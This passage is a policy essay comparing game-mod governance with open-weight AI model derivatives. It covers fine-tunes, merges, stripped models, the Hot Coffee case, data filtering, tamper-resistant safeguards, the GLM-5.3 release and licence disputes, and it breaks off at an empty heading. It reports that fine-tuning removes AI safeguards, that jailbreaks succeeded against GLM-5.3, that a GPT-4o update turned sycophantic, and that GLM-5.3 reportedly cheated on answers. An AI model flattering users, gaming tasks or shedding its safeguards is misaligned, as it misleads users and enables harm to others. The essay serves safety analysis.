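# Governing open-weight model derivatives: what the history of game modding suggests

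## Game mods and open-weight model derivatives

A mod is a player-made file that changes a published game. Some mods repaint a sword or fix a bug, and the largest add whole countries or replace the rules. Players have written mods since the 1980s and have mostly given them away.

A similar practice has developed around AI models. Some developers publish models that anyone can download, run and change. Other people upload modified versions, which others then modify further. Most of this sharing happens on a few large websites, as it does with mods.

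Game companies and mod sites have spent about twenty-five years working out who may alter what, which files a site should host and what to do when a bad one gets through. Whether their answers carry over to AI models depends heavily on how similar mod files and model files are, and on whom each can harm.

### Mods, modpacks and the sites that carry them

The publisher is the company that owns and sells the original game. A modder writes mods for that game. A modpack is a bundle of mods, sometimes several hundred, that someone has chosen and configured to run together and that a player can install all at once. A mod platform is a site or service that hosts mods. It accepts uploads, gives each file a page with a description and a download count, and decides which files may stay up.

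In a 2020 client alert, the law firm WSGR begins its history of modding with *Adventure Construction Set*, a kit for building adventure games that Electronic Arts published in 1984. According to the alert, one of the first large modding communities formed around the 1993 shooter *Doom*. Some mods became more popular than the original games, including *Counter-Strike*, which two modders released in 1999 as a mod of Valve's *Half-Life*, and *Defense of the Ancients*, a 2003 mod of *Warcraft III*. Valve had itself built *Half-Life* by modifying the engine of an older game, *Quake*.

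Early mods were hosted on fan sites and often disappeared with them. In 2001 Robin Scott, known online as Dark0ne, started a site for the role-playing game *Morrowind* so that modders could share their work "without worrying it would vanish into the internet", as Scott wrote in *An Update From Dark0ne* on stepping down in 2025. The site expanded to more games and became Nexus Mods, which had a team of 40 by 2025. CurseForge, now owned by Overwolf, became the main site for *Minecraft* mods. Valve built the Steam Workshop into Steam, its game store, so that players get mods from the same program they used to buy the game. Modders still use small sites, but the rules of these few platforms now apply to most people who install mods.

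### How people alter a model

An AI model consists of numbers called weights, often billions of them, that determine what it produces from a given input. Training gradually adjusts the weights until the outputs are good enough. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and change. A derivative is a model made by changing an existing model, called the base model, or combining it with others. Developers build most open language models from other language models, as Ritch notes in *Spanner* (2026), a paper on measuring which models descend from which.

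The oldest way to make a derivative is to fine-tune the base model, which means training it further on new data, such as court judgments or conversations in Portuguese. The result, also called a fine-tune, is a complete model of the same size as its base, with most of the weights slightly changed. Further training can also undo earlier training. Developers usually train their chat models to refuse certain harmful requests, and a derivative that has lost those refusals is called a stripped model.

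Fine-tuning every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory. An adapter avoids most of that cost. The best-known type is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, and it works layer by layer. Take one layer of the base model, whose weights form a rectangular table of numbers, or matrix, W. The fine-tuner leaves W alone and trains two much thinner matrices, B and A, whose product has the same shape as W. When the model runs, the layer uses

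W′ = W + BA

The adapter is small because B and A are thin. Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16.8 million numbers. At rank 16, B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Each holds 65,536 numbers, so the adapter holds 131,072 for this layer, or 0.8 percent as many as W. BA can express only fairly simple changes to W, but these are often enough to teach a model a style or a narrow task. An adapter file does nothing without its base model, and in that respect it is the closest thing in AI to a game mod.

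A merge requires no training at all. Write θ₀ for all the weights of a base model and θ₁, θ₂ and so on for the weights of several fine-tunes of it. Subtracting θ₀ from a fine-tune leaves the changes that the fine-tuning made. The person merging scales each set of changes by a chosen factor λ and adds them all back to the base:

θ = θ₀ + Σ λᵢ(θᵢ − θ₀)

With two fine-tunes and both factors at one half, θ₀ cancels out and the merge is the average of the two. A factor above 1 exaggerates what a fine-tune learned, and a negative factor pushes the model away from it. Gabriel Ilharco and colleagues published the method in 2023 and named it task arithmetic, and it has many variants. It only works if the models have the same layout, so that each number in one lines up with its counterpart in the other. If they do, an ordinary computer can merge them, and the person merging doesn't need the parent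 models' training data.

A quantized copy is the same model with its weights rounded to fewer digits. At 16 bits per weight, a model with eight billion weights takes up 16 gigabytes. At 4 bits, it takes up about 4 gigabytes and fits on a laptop, but loses some quality. People also drop layers from a model, or splice layers from one model into another. Distillation doesn't meet the definition of a derivative, because it trains a new model to imitate another model's outputs and copies none of its weights.

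A merge resembles a modpack in that both combine other people's work, but the mods in a pack remain separate files. Since August 2026, users of CurseForge's app have been able to review a pack's contents before installing it and leave out mods they don't want (CurseForge, 2026). A merge produces a single set of weights in which the parent models are no longer separate, so nobody can remove one parent without knowing what else went into the merge and in what proportions.

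### The size and shape of the two ecosystems

A model hub is a platform that hosts models for download. The largest, Hugging Face, listed 3,265,679 models on 23 November 2026, including 441,895 tagged for text generation, according to Ritch. The total includes base models and derivatives, and covers models that sort images or transcribe speech as well as those that write. The collection has grown by about three quarters since the snapshot of the whole site in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025), which contained 1.86 million models.

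PC Gamer's *The world's biggest mod site pops the cork on 10 billion downloads* reported that Nexus Mods had 539,682 mods by 128,361 authors in February 2024. By August 2026 it had 916,419 mods for 5,098 games (ケシノ, 2026, *大手Mod共有サイトNexusModsの累計DL数が250億回突破！半分以上は『スカイリムSE』が占める*), and in November 2026 it announced its millionth (PlayGround.ru, *Nexus Mods преодолела отметку в миллион опубликованных модов*). These figures imply about 28,000 new mods a month since August, more than twice the earlier pace, though the August and November counts may not include the same things. CurseForge advertises over 500,000 mods by 134,000 authors, and *Minecraft* alone passed 300,000 in August. By number of files, Hugging Face is around three times the size of the biggest mod site.

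Download counts are much harder to compare. Nexus Mods has passed 25 billion downloads, and CurseForge claims more than 100 billion. Overwolf expected over 32 billion in 2025 alone, according to GamesBeat's *Overwolf paid out $300M to creators so far this year* (2025). *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) reports 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face between June 2020 and August 2025, but it counts each user at most once a day per model and excludes models with fewer than 200 downloads. On CurseForge, one player who installs a pack of 350 mods adds 350 to the total, according to GuruGamer's *CurseForge Achieves Monumental 100 Billion Downloads for Minecraft Mods*. These different counting methods must explain a good part of the gap.

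Mod and model downloads are both very concentrated. Mods for *Skyrim Special Edition* account for about 12.8 billion of the 25 billion downloads on Nexus Mods. On Hugging Face, Longpre and colleagues found that 2,875 heavily used models drew 49.6 percent of all downloads, while about a million models with fewer than 200 downloads each made up 2.4 percent. A hub could therefore cover half of its downloads by looking closely at a few thousand models. That is encouraging for harms that grow with a file's popularity, but much less so for harms that one determined person could do with an obscure file.

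Laufer and colleagues also traced which models descend from which. They used Hugging Face's public interface to collect the metadata of every model on the site, including the tags where an uploader can name a parent model and the type of change. They then drew a graph with a point for each model and an arrow between each model and its named parent. Each connected group of points is a family. If nobody merges models, each model has at most one parent and the family is a tree.

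One example is Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM whose family had 147 members over five generations. Eighteen were derived directly from IBM's model, five of them fine-tunes and thirteen quantized copies. Only two of the eighteen, both fine-tunes, had further derivatives, and nearly all the remaining members descended from one or the other. In general, people seldom build on quantized copies and adapters, so model families grow beyond the first generation mainly through fine-tunes. Merges were considerably rarer than any other kind of derivative.

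Most families are broad and shallow, though a few lines run to nearly 40 generations. Among the fine-tunes, the researchers counted 191,072 parent–child pairs but only 40,922 chains of three generations and 10,965 of four. They also counted about 120 million pairs of siblings. That figure is so large partly because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of children (a parent with 500 children yields 124,750 pairs), but it also means that a small number of base models have very many direct children. FLUX.1-dev, an image generator from Black Forest Labs, had the most.

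Derivatives one step from a famous base model are easier to govern because it is obvious which maker to ask about them. Dozens of uploaders would have to preserve a notice or record for it to reach the fortieth generation, and the study gives reason to doubt that they would. The researchers compared models' metadata and found that siblings resembled each other more than they resembled their parent. Fine-tuners tend to change the original in the same ways. They drop languages other than English, write descriptions about half as long as the parent's, and often attach looser licences.

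The trees contain only the links that uploaders chose to record, so omissions make families look smaller than they are. The study also treats two sizes of the same developer's model as unrelated unless somebody recorded a link between them. Its counts of relatives are best read as minimums.

### Who corresponds to whom

| Games | AI models | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher, such as Bethesda | AI developer, such as Meta, Alibaba or IBM | Makes the original and sets the terms for changing it |
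| Mod platform, such as Nexus Mods | Model hub, such as Hugging Face or Civitai | Hosts the files and enforces house rules |
| Modder | Fine-tuner | Changes the original and uploads the result |
| Player | User | Downloads the file and runs it |

The analogy is weakest between game publishers and the developers of open-weight models. A publisher sells its game, and active modding helps it sell more copies for longer, so it has income to protect and a reason to stay on good terms with modders. The developer of an open-weight model has already given the model away. It may hope to gain reputation or customers for its other services, but it has no sale to withhold from a fine-tuner who ignores its terms.

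Both game mods and open-weight models also reach users through intermediaries. In games, some people assemble modpacks but write no mods themselves. Longpre and colleagues describe a growing group of intermediaries who quantize, repackage and adapt other developers' models. Many people who use an open-weight model get it from someone other than its maker. One intermediary, lmstudio-community, which mostly publishes quantized copies, drew 16.4 percent of the downloads of models created between August 2024 and August 2025. DeepSeek, the Chinese laboratory whose R1 was the most downloaded single model of that year, drew 9.6 percent under its own name.

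A player normally installs a mod on one machine for personal use, but the user of a model may be a company that offers it through a website, where thousands of people rely on it without seeing the hub, the file or its description. The closest equivalent in gaming is someone who runs a modded server for others.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Most mods need a game that the player has bought. *Skywind*, a volunteer project to rebuild *Morrowind* inside the newer *Skyrim*, will require players to own both. Even after a mod has spread widely, it must still work with a product that the publisher controls and can update. But a fine-tune, a merge or a quantized copy is a complete model. Once downloaded, it runs without the base model, the developer or an internet connection.

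Some games are closer to open-weight models because their source code is public. id Software published the source code of *Doom* for non-profit use in 1997, and Electronic Arts released the code of an old *Command & Conquer* game on even freer terms in 2020. Some model derivatives are also closer to mods, since an adapter depends on a base model much as a mod depends on its game. This gives the developer little control, though, because anyone can download the base model for free. Anyone can also add the adapter's update BA to the base weights W, save the sum and publish it as a full model.

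A bad mod mostly hurts the person who installs it. It crashes the game, ruins a saved campaign or, at worst, carries malware that steals passwords. The main exception is cheating, which harms other players. In 2019 the publisher Take-Two sued the makers of Evolve, a "cheat menu" for *Grand Theft Auto* that gave its users godlike powers over other players, and WSGR observes that game companies seem more willing to enforce their rights when a mod helps people cheat. A model file can also carry malware, but misuse of a model usually means that it does exactly what its user wants and harms someone else, such as the target of a fraud or the woman whose face appears in a fake pornographic image.

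Enforcement that relies on dissatisfied users to report problems will work much less well for models than it has for mods. A player whose computer has caught a virus from a mod will complain, warn others and welcome a scanner. A person who has downloaded a stripped model in order to misuse it has nothing to complain about, and the eventual victim has probably never heard of the hub it came from.

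People can also look inside a mod. Much of it is pictures, sound, text and scripts, which a moderator can open directly. Compiled code takes more effort, but a decompiler will turn a lot of it back into code a programmer can follow. Players made the first *Minecraft* mods by decompiling the game and editing the result. Reading a large mod is slow, and a skilled author can hide things in it, but a moderator can begin to work out what a file is for by reading it.

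Moderators cannot tell what a fine-tune is for by reading its weights. A fine-tune that helps doctors write up their notes and one that helps criminals write convincing emails are both long lists of numbers, and the lists will be nearly identical if the two share a base model. A moderator can rely on the name and description the uploader supplied, or can run the model on a set of test questions, which takes computing time and shows only how it answers those questions. Ritch computes a distance between two models from their weights alone, and a short distance is good evidence that they share an ancestor. The distance does not show what the descendant is for, and Ritch leaves open how far a fine-tune can drift from its base before the original safeguards stop working.

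## What the original maker leaves in the product

Before release, game publishers and AI developers can remove content they don't want anyone to use, or leave it in and disable it. Nobody can do either to copies that other people already have. In 2005, a hidden scene in a best-selling game showed that disabling content achieves little when players can change the files.

### Hot Coffee

Rockstar Games developed the crime game *Grand Theft Auto: San Andreas*, and Take-Two Interactive published it. Its makers programmed an interactive sex scene, then disabled it but left the code on every disc. The discs also held unused image files, called skins, that showed female characters partly or completely naked. Players could not reach any of this material in normal play, according to the Federal Trade Commission's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2006), which set out the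 US consumer protection agency's case against the two companies.

In September 2004 the companies submitted the PlayStation 2 version to the Entertainment Software Rating Board (ESRB), which assigns age ratings to games in North America. They did not tell the board about the scene or the skins. The board's published rules did not require them to, since nobody could access this material without modifying the code. The board rated the game M, for players aged 17 and older, and it went on sale in October.

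PC and Xbox versions followed on 7 June 2005. Two days later, players posted a program online, which became known as Hot Coffee, that enabled the scene on a PC. A later version also put the nude skins on several characters. Rockstar at first blamed hackers for altering its game, but that became hard to defend once console players reached the same scene on their own discs. PC owners needed only one download, but console owners had to modify the machine or attach an accessory, install special software and enter cheat codes.

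On 20 July the ESRB revoked the game's M rating, and Take-Two and Rockstar agreed not to contest a change to AO, for adults only. The minimum age for AO is only one year higher than for M, but most retailers decided not to sell the AO version. The companies also agreed to relabel or recall all existing stock and to offer a patch that disabled the scene. In September they released a second edition without the hidden material, again rated M. When the FTC announced a settlement in June 2006, it reported that Take-Two put the cost of returned games at $24.5 million.

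The FTC's complaint was about advertising. The companies had told parents that the ESRB had rated the game's content when the discs held content the board had never seen. The settlement required them to disclose any content relevant to a rating and to set up a system for reviewing everything in a game before submitting it. Future violations could bring fines of up to $11,000 each. The companies were not fined for the original conduct, and GameSpot's *FTC ends 'Hot Coffee' probe* described Take-Two as "extremely pleased".

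The modders had supplied a way to turn on the content, but the scene, the pictures and the discs came from the companies. The regulators treated the companies as responsible for all of it, including the parts they had disabled. The ESRB also changed its rules to require publishers to disclose or remove relevant content on a disc, even if they never meant players to reach it.

That remedy came too late for copies already sold. The patch worked only for people who installed it, and anyone who wanted the scene could skip the patch.

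### The *Oblivion* re-rating

Less than a year later, the ESRB applied similar reasoning to a less clear case. Bethesda had released *The Elder Scrolls IV: Oblivion*, a fantasy role-playing game, in March 2006 with a T rating, for players aged 13 and older. In May the board raised the rating to M and gave two reasons. One was a locked-out art file in the PC version that, with a mod, let people play with topless female characters. The other was that the game contained more detailed blood and gore than the board had considered in its original rating.

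Bethesda replied that *Oblivion* had no nudity unless somebody altered it, and that a publisher could not control what other people did to its game. The company disagreed with the decision but accepted it. Shops relabeled the boxes, and there was no recall.

Bethesda was plainly responsible for the gore, which every player could see without a mod. Responsibility for the nudity is harder to assign. Bethesda shipped the art file, but it showed only a character's bare torso, not a working sex scene with its own controls, and a modder had to make it visible. Because the board cited the gore and the nudity together, nobody outside it can tell whether the art file alone would have changed the rating.

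Many modders have since painted their own nude skins. They supply both the picture and the means of showing it, so the publisher has nothing to disclose or delete. The rule that came out of 2005 and 2006 therefore covers only what the publisher shipped. It is workable because a publisher can list what is on its own disc.

### Refusals and what they cover

AI developers usually build a chat model in two stages. During pretraining, the model acquires most of its knowledge from an enormous collection of text. During post-training, the developer shapes how the model behaves and teaches it to refuse certain requests. A model that learns to refuse a question about making a pathogen more dangerous can still have in its weights whatever it absorbed about pathogens during pretraining. Like the scene on the *San Andreas* disc, the knowledge is there but out of reach in normal use.

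Others routinely remove the refusals that a developer trains into a model. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) count thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. They conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so the practical aim is to make removing them laborious.

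How hard a safeguard needs to be to remove depends on who has to remove it. On consoles, each *San Andreas* player had to unlock the disabled content themselves, which must have put many off. On PCs, a few people did the work once and everyone else downloaded the modification. Models with their safeguards removed spread in the same way. A safeguard that takes a skilled person three weeks to remove will stop most people only until someone does the work and uploads the modified model.

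An AI developer is in a worse position than Rockstar was with Hot Coffee, for two reasons. Rockstar knew the scene was there because its own staff had made it, while an AI developer often learns what a model can do only by testing it. Rockstar could also remove the scene by deleting some files, but a model's unwanted ability is spread over billions of weights that its other abilities also depend on.

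Open-weight models are also harder to recall. Casper and colleagues contrast two releases by OpenAI. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, which it runs on its own servers, and outside testers found the new version excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It couldn't do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month, because existing copies would keep working even if OpenAI stopped distributing the file.

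Developers can at least adopt the ESRB's later rule and examine what they are about to ship, including what they have disabled. Before releasing gpt-oss in 2025, OpenAI researchers led by Eric Wallace trained copies of it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, to learn what a malicious user might get out of it. The copies performed worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI already judged to be below its threshold for high risk, and the company released gpt-oss. Such a test is the closest AI equivalent to declaring everything on a game disc, but it covers only the forms of tampering that the testers try and can't account for better techniques found later.

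### Filtering the training data

If a model picks up dangerous knowledge during pretraining, a developer can try to keep that knowledge out of the pretraining text, so that removing the model's refusals would not expose it. *Deep Ignorance* (Kyle O'Brien and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough public test of this idea.

The researchers trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on about 550 billion tokens of text (a token is a word or part of a word). Some models were trained on the full collection, and others on a version without documents on topics relevant to biological weapons. To filter the text, the researchers first used a list of specialist terms to flag suspicious documents with little computation, then used a small trained classifier to select which of those to discard. They measured the effect with multiple-choice questions on biology that serves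 as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. They then attacked their own models by fine-tuning them on the kind of text the filter had removed.

The filtered models did far worse on the biology questions but as well as before on unrelated subjects. They also resisted the attacks through 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens. Safeguards that developers add after pretraining had typically failed within a few dozen steps, and the filtered models lasted more than ten times as long as the best of those the researchers tested.

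Those 300 million tokens are only about one part in 1,800 of the original training text. The experiment shows that casual tampering won't restore the missing knowledge, but it doesn't rule out that a group with a good collection of biology papers and a large computing budget could restore it.

Filtering takes little computing. Casper and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, put the filtering in that experiment at under 1 percent of the computing used to train the model. The bigger drawback was that the filter also removed many harmless documents. A developer may also discover that a filter has failed only at the end of a long training run, and may then have to start again.

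The best-known weakness is that a filtered model can still use information it is given. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied relevant passages along with the question, as a search tool would, the models used them well. A model that has never learned some piece of virology may be able to read a paper on it and apply what it reads. This matters more now that people commonly run models as agents with web access.

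Results elsewhere have been mixed. Casper and colleagues cite other studies in which filtering substantially reduced models' knowledge of biological risks, but also work by Wallace's team, which found one version of filtering ineffective on gpt-oss. They tentatively conclude from the studies so far that filtering seems durable when it removes a whole field of science or engineering, but does little about narrow scientific topics or tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to comply with harmful requests. They also leave open whether larger models need stricter filters, which matters because the leading open-weight models are around a hundred times the size of those in *Deep Ignorance*.

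Hacking may be the hardest knowledge to leave out of a model, because attacking a program and repairing it take largely the same knowledge. A model without it would be a poor programmer. Casper and colleagues list this as an open problem. Biology has some of the same overlap, but far fewer users would miss advanced virology if it were left out.

Filtering a base model's training data has one advantage over any notice or label, which is that fine-tuners can't carelessly undo it. They may cut a description or loosen a licence, but every descendant inherits a gap in the model's knowledge unless somebody deliberately fills it. Since so many derivatives come from so few base models, filtering by a few developers would affect a large part of the ecosystem. It would not stop people who want the missing knowledge, because they can start from another developer's unfiltered model.

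### Training that resists tampering

Other researchers have accepted that the model will contain the knowledge and have tried to make the safeguards hard to train away. Rishub Tamirisa and colleagues published an influential method in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). Their training procedure repeatedly simulates a fine-tuning attack, measures how harmful the attacked copy has become, and adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would accomplish less.

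In outline, let θ be the model's weights and A(θ) the weights that result when someone applies attack A to them. The procedure looks for the θ that makes this sum as small as possible:

L(θ) + λ · H(A(θ))

Here L measures how badly the model does on ordinary tasks, H measures how capable of harm the model is after an attack, averaged over many simulated attacks, and λ sets how much weight the developer gives one relative to the other. Unlike ordinary safety training, which accounts only for how θ itself behaves, this method also accounts for what θ could easily become.

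Tamirisa and colleagues reported that their safeguards survived much longer attacks than earlier ones had, though the model lost some general ability. But the model was trained only against certain attacks, and a real attacker can choose another. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Xiangyu Qi and colleagues re-examined this method and an earlier one, and found that modest changes to the test conditions could make the protection collapse. They were mainly warning about evaluation. The people who build a defence are rarely the best people to break it, and it can look durable because they tested it on a narrow set of attacks.

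A developer releases weights partly so that other people can adapt them. Training against harmful fine-tunes therefore has to block those while still allowing other changes, which is difficult because the two can involve very similar operations on the weights. *San Andreas* didn't have this problem, because its makers could delete one scene and leave the rest of the game open to modders.

Data filtering has better evidence behind it than tamper-resistant training, though most of that evidence comes from small models and one field of science. Casper and colleagues treat tamper-resistant training as an additional layer of defence, and the evidence so far doesn't support a larger role for it.

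### The delayed release of GLM-5.3

On 14 August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI and a leading developer of open-weight models, announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that the company wanted time to test and strengthen its controls. Selected security partners would have access in the meantime. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, told Baptista and Chen of Reuters that, to Wagner's knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had previously cited safety in public as a reason for delaying weights.

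Z.ai released the weights on 28 August, under a licence with a special condition for very large cloud providers. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3* (2026), states that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected" as the company scaled up post-training. Axios reported that Z.ai had trained the model on cybersecurity tasks, so the surprise can only have been about the speed. The card compares the new model with its predecessor and with closed competitors:

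| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Best closed model listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: finding flaws (% of 1,507 tasks) | 77.2 | 84.5 | 83.8 |
| ExploitGym: exploiting flaws (of 869 tasks, six-hour limit) | 39 | 130 | 293 |
| ExploitBench: exploiting flaws (average score) | 24.4 | 54.4 | 78.0 |

GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models at finding flaws but was well behind them at turning flaws into working attacks, though it more than doubled its predecessor's scores there. It uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all of the improvement came from post-training. Filtering the pretraining text would therefore not by itself have prevented this growth in hacking ability, and a well-equipped outsider with the older model's weights could in principle have trained it in the same direction.

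Anthropic, whose models compete with Z.ai's, published *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) a month after the release. The assessment found that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits autonomously. Five months earlier, Anthropic had introduced Claude Mythos Preview as the first model able to do this at a sophisticated level. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time but never worked against Claude models with their safeguards on. The assessment also cites the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which on 17 September called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. The security company Irregular also tested the model and recorded some successful multistage attacks, according to *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*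 (Pogorelec, 2026).

Anthropic has a commercial interest in showing that open models are less safe than its own, but the weakness it measured is consistent with the protections Z.ai said it had added. Baptista and Chen list three: systems that screen risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Screening and monitoring are done by programs separate from the model. They can work well on Z.ai's own servers, but Casper and colleagues point out that anyone who runs the weights elsewhere can trivially switch these programs off. Only the refusal training is part of the weights. Even if Anthropic's testers had never got past it, fine-tuners could have started trying to remove it the day the weights came out.

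In *GLM-5.3*, a German article on the release, Cornelißen (2026) says that outsiders cannot judge what the two weeks achieved and argues that hardware is the real barrier. The model has 753 billion weights and takes up 1,508 gigabytes in its original form. The smallest quantized copy available at the time still needed 217 gigabytes and lost a good deal of quality. Cornelißen reasons that someone who can afford the hardware to run it could also have paid $20 for access to a commercial model.

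That argument underrates what a criminal gains from using a model without a provider. A commercial provider can refuse a request, notice a pattern of attacks and close the account, and Cornelißen concedes that a self-hosted model lacks these controls. The hardware requirement hasn't kept the model obscure either. Its Hugging Face page has shown 410,074 downloads in a month, three fine-tunes and 37 quantized versions. Many of those downloads may be automated or repeated, and some come from defenders, who can use the model to check their own code without a provider blocking the analysis.

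The delay is easier to defend as a head start for defenders than as a period of hardening. Security partners who get a model first can find and fix flaws before attackers can use it. Anthropic had given selected organisations early access to Mythos Preview for this purpose, and Fasano and colleagues report that those organisations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. But two weeks is very little time to find flaws, write fixes and get users to install them. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that GLM-5.2 trailed the best closed models in hacking by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. Defenders who can use the closed models already have that much of a head start, and Z.ai's delay lengthened it only slightly.

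DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026) contrasts Z.ai's temporary limits with the lasting ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting security flaws. A company can maintain a registration requirement indefinitely only if the model stays on its own servers.

### Restricted modding tools

Many game publishers keep control after release by limiting what mods can change. They publish official tools and build the game to load only certain kinds of changes. The two main editions of *Minecraft* differ in how much they allow. Mods for the Java edition are ordinary programs and can alter almost anything. Add-ons for the Bedrock edition, which runs on consoles and phones, are mostly data files and scripts that can call only the functions the developer provides.

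Consoles allow even tighter limits. When Bethesda brought mods to *Skyrim* on consoles in 2016, Xbox players could install mods with new artwork and sounds. Sony permitted only mods that used material already in the game, so a PlayStation modder could rearrange Bethesda's castles and monsters but not add new ones. Neither console could run the add-on programs that many ambitious PC mods depend on.

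Sony's rule bars any picture or sound that a modder adds, including pornography and other companies' characters. By its terms, it would not have barred Hot Coffee, which added no artwork and only enabled content already on the disc. Restricting modders to the publisher's own material works only to the extent that the publisher knows what that material contains, which is why the ESRB's disclosure rule and the console limits complement each other.

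These limits hold because the manufacturer controls the machine. A console runs only software that the manufacturer has approved, the game loads only mods that fit its rules, and a player who wants more has to break into the hardware, as some *San Andreas* players did. Downloaded weights, however, run on the user's computer, in software that the user chooses and can rewrite. A developer can publish an official fine-tuning tool that rejects harmful training data, but nobody has to use it, and the weights can't prevent another program from changing them.

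The AI counterpart of a console is a fine-tuning service. The developer keeps the weights, customers send in their training data, and the resulting model runs on the developer's servers. The developer can inspect the data, test the model and shut it down. Customers may still be able to remove safeguards, as researchers did through such services in several of the studies that Casper and colleagues cite. When that happens, the developer can at least close the account and delete the derivative, which it cannot do when the model is stored on someone else's computer.

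## Licences and permission to modify

Once a game or a set of weights is on other people's computers, its maker has to rely on the law to control what they do with it. A licence sets out what the owner permits, and it draws on both copyright and contract law. Copyright gives an author the exclusive right to copy a work, distribute it and make new works based on it. The author can enforce that right against anyone, including people who never saw the licence. A contract binds only those who agreed to it, but it can cover conduct that copyright doesn't, such as cheating in a game.

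A game's licence and any permission to modify it usually appear in an end-user licence agreement (EULA), which players accept when they install the game. A typical EULA forbids copying and reverse engineering, and either bans mods or sets terms for them. Some publishers also claim ownership of the mods. Under Blizzard's 2020 policy, Blizzard owns every custom game that players build with its editors, WSGR reports. Valve had earlier bought the rights to *Defense of the Ancients* from its modder, and had argued with Blizzard for years over who owned it.

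Breaking a EULA doesn't always infringe copyright. *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010) concerned a bot that played *World of Warcraft* while its owner was away. The Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, held that players who used the bot broke their contract with Blizzard but did not infringe copyright, because the ban on bots had nothing to do with copying or altering the game. Blizzard still won part of the case under a separate law against bypassing technical protections. Most bans on misusing AI models also restrict how people use a work, so breaking them may likewise breach a contract without infringing copyright.

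### Four disputes over mods

*Duke Nukem 3D*, a 1996 shooter, came with an editor for building new levels. FormGen, which held the rights, encouraged players to share their levels online for free. A company called Micro Star downloaded 300 of them, put them on a CD and sold it as *Nuke It*. Micro Star then asked a court to declare this lawful, and FormGen counterclaimed.

Micro Star sold a CD of 300 levels that players had built for FormGen's game. The level files contained none of FormGen's artwork. They only specified which pictures from the game's own library went where, and Micro Star argued that such a list of instructions could not be a derivative work. The Ninth Circuit disagreed in 1998. It found that the files described the resulting scenes in exact detail, and that the scenes were new adventures of FormGen's hero and therefore sequels, which only the copyright owner may authorise.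 Micro Star also argued that FormGen had given up its rights by encouraging players to build levels. But FormGen's licence required players to share their levels for free, so whatever rights FormGen had given up did not include the right to sell them. The people who had built the levels on the CD were not parties to the case. Micro Star lost the right to sell the CD, and players went on exchanging free levels.

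Sixteen years later, one contributor used a licence to stop a project that a publisher owned. CraftBukkit was a popular program for running modded *Minecraft* servers. It combined volunteers' code with code decompiled from the server program made by Mojang, the game's developer. The volunteers had contributed under the GPL and LGPL, copyleft licences that let anyone change and share the code as long as they pass on the same freedoms. When the project's leader tried to close it in August 2014, Mojang announced that it had owned CraftBukkit since hiring the core team two years earlier.

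In September one of the volunteers, Wesley Wolfe, sent a takedown notice under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, the US law that lets copyright owners ask websites to remove infringing copies. Wolfe had written some of the code and still owned it. Others could distribute that code only as part of a program that met the copyleft terms, but Mojang had confirmed that it had never put its server code under any open licence. On this argument nobody, including Mojang's own project, could lawfully distribute the two together. The downloads came down, along with those of Spigot, a popular offshoot.

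Within months, Spigot's developers got around the problem by releasing a tool that downloaded Mojang's server from Mojang and applied their changes on the user's own machine. They no longer distributed the combined program. AI researchers later took a similar approach with Vicuna, a fine-tuned version of Meta's LLaMA. Meta's first LLaMA licence, in 2023, didn't allow people to redistribute the weights, so the Vicuna team published only the differences between its weights and Meta's. Anyone who already had LLaMA could add those differences to its weights to get Vicuna.

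Adam Vierra spent eight years building *Pokémon Prism* by altering an older *Pokémon* game, whose copyright and trademarks gave Nintendo a strong claim. In December 2016, days before the planned release, Nintendo's lawyers sent a letter demanding that he stop. He did, and the dispute never reached a court. But anonymous players then leaked a nearly finished copy, and others kept fixing its bugs without him.

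In June 2017 Take-Two sent a similar demand to the developers of OpenIV, a tool for opening and editing the data files of *Grand Theft Auto* games. Many single-player mods depended on it. Take-Two claimed that OpenIV helped people defeat the game's security features. The developers believed they could win in court but didn't want to spend months there, so they stopped distributing the tool. Rockstar said the concern was malicious mods that let people harass others in the online version.

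Players posted tens of thousands of negative reviews of the game. Later that month, Rockstar announced that Take-Two would generally not sue over mods that were single-player and non-commercial and did not infringe other companies' rights, and OpenIV returned. The announcement changed Take-Two's policy, but the company kept its legal rights. In 2019, according to WSGR, it sued the modders behind a *Red Dead Redemption* project that included a way to run the game on PCs, where Take-Two had not yet released it.

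Only the first of these disputes produced a judgment. The outcome of the other three depended on whether an identifiable person was willing to fight, and the people who finished *Prism* had much less to fear because they were anonymous. Rockstar's complaint about harassment was the only reason any claimant gave that concerned harm to other people.

### What model licences require

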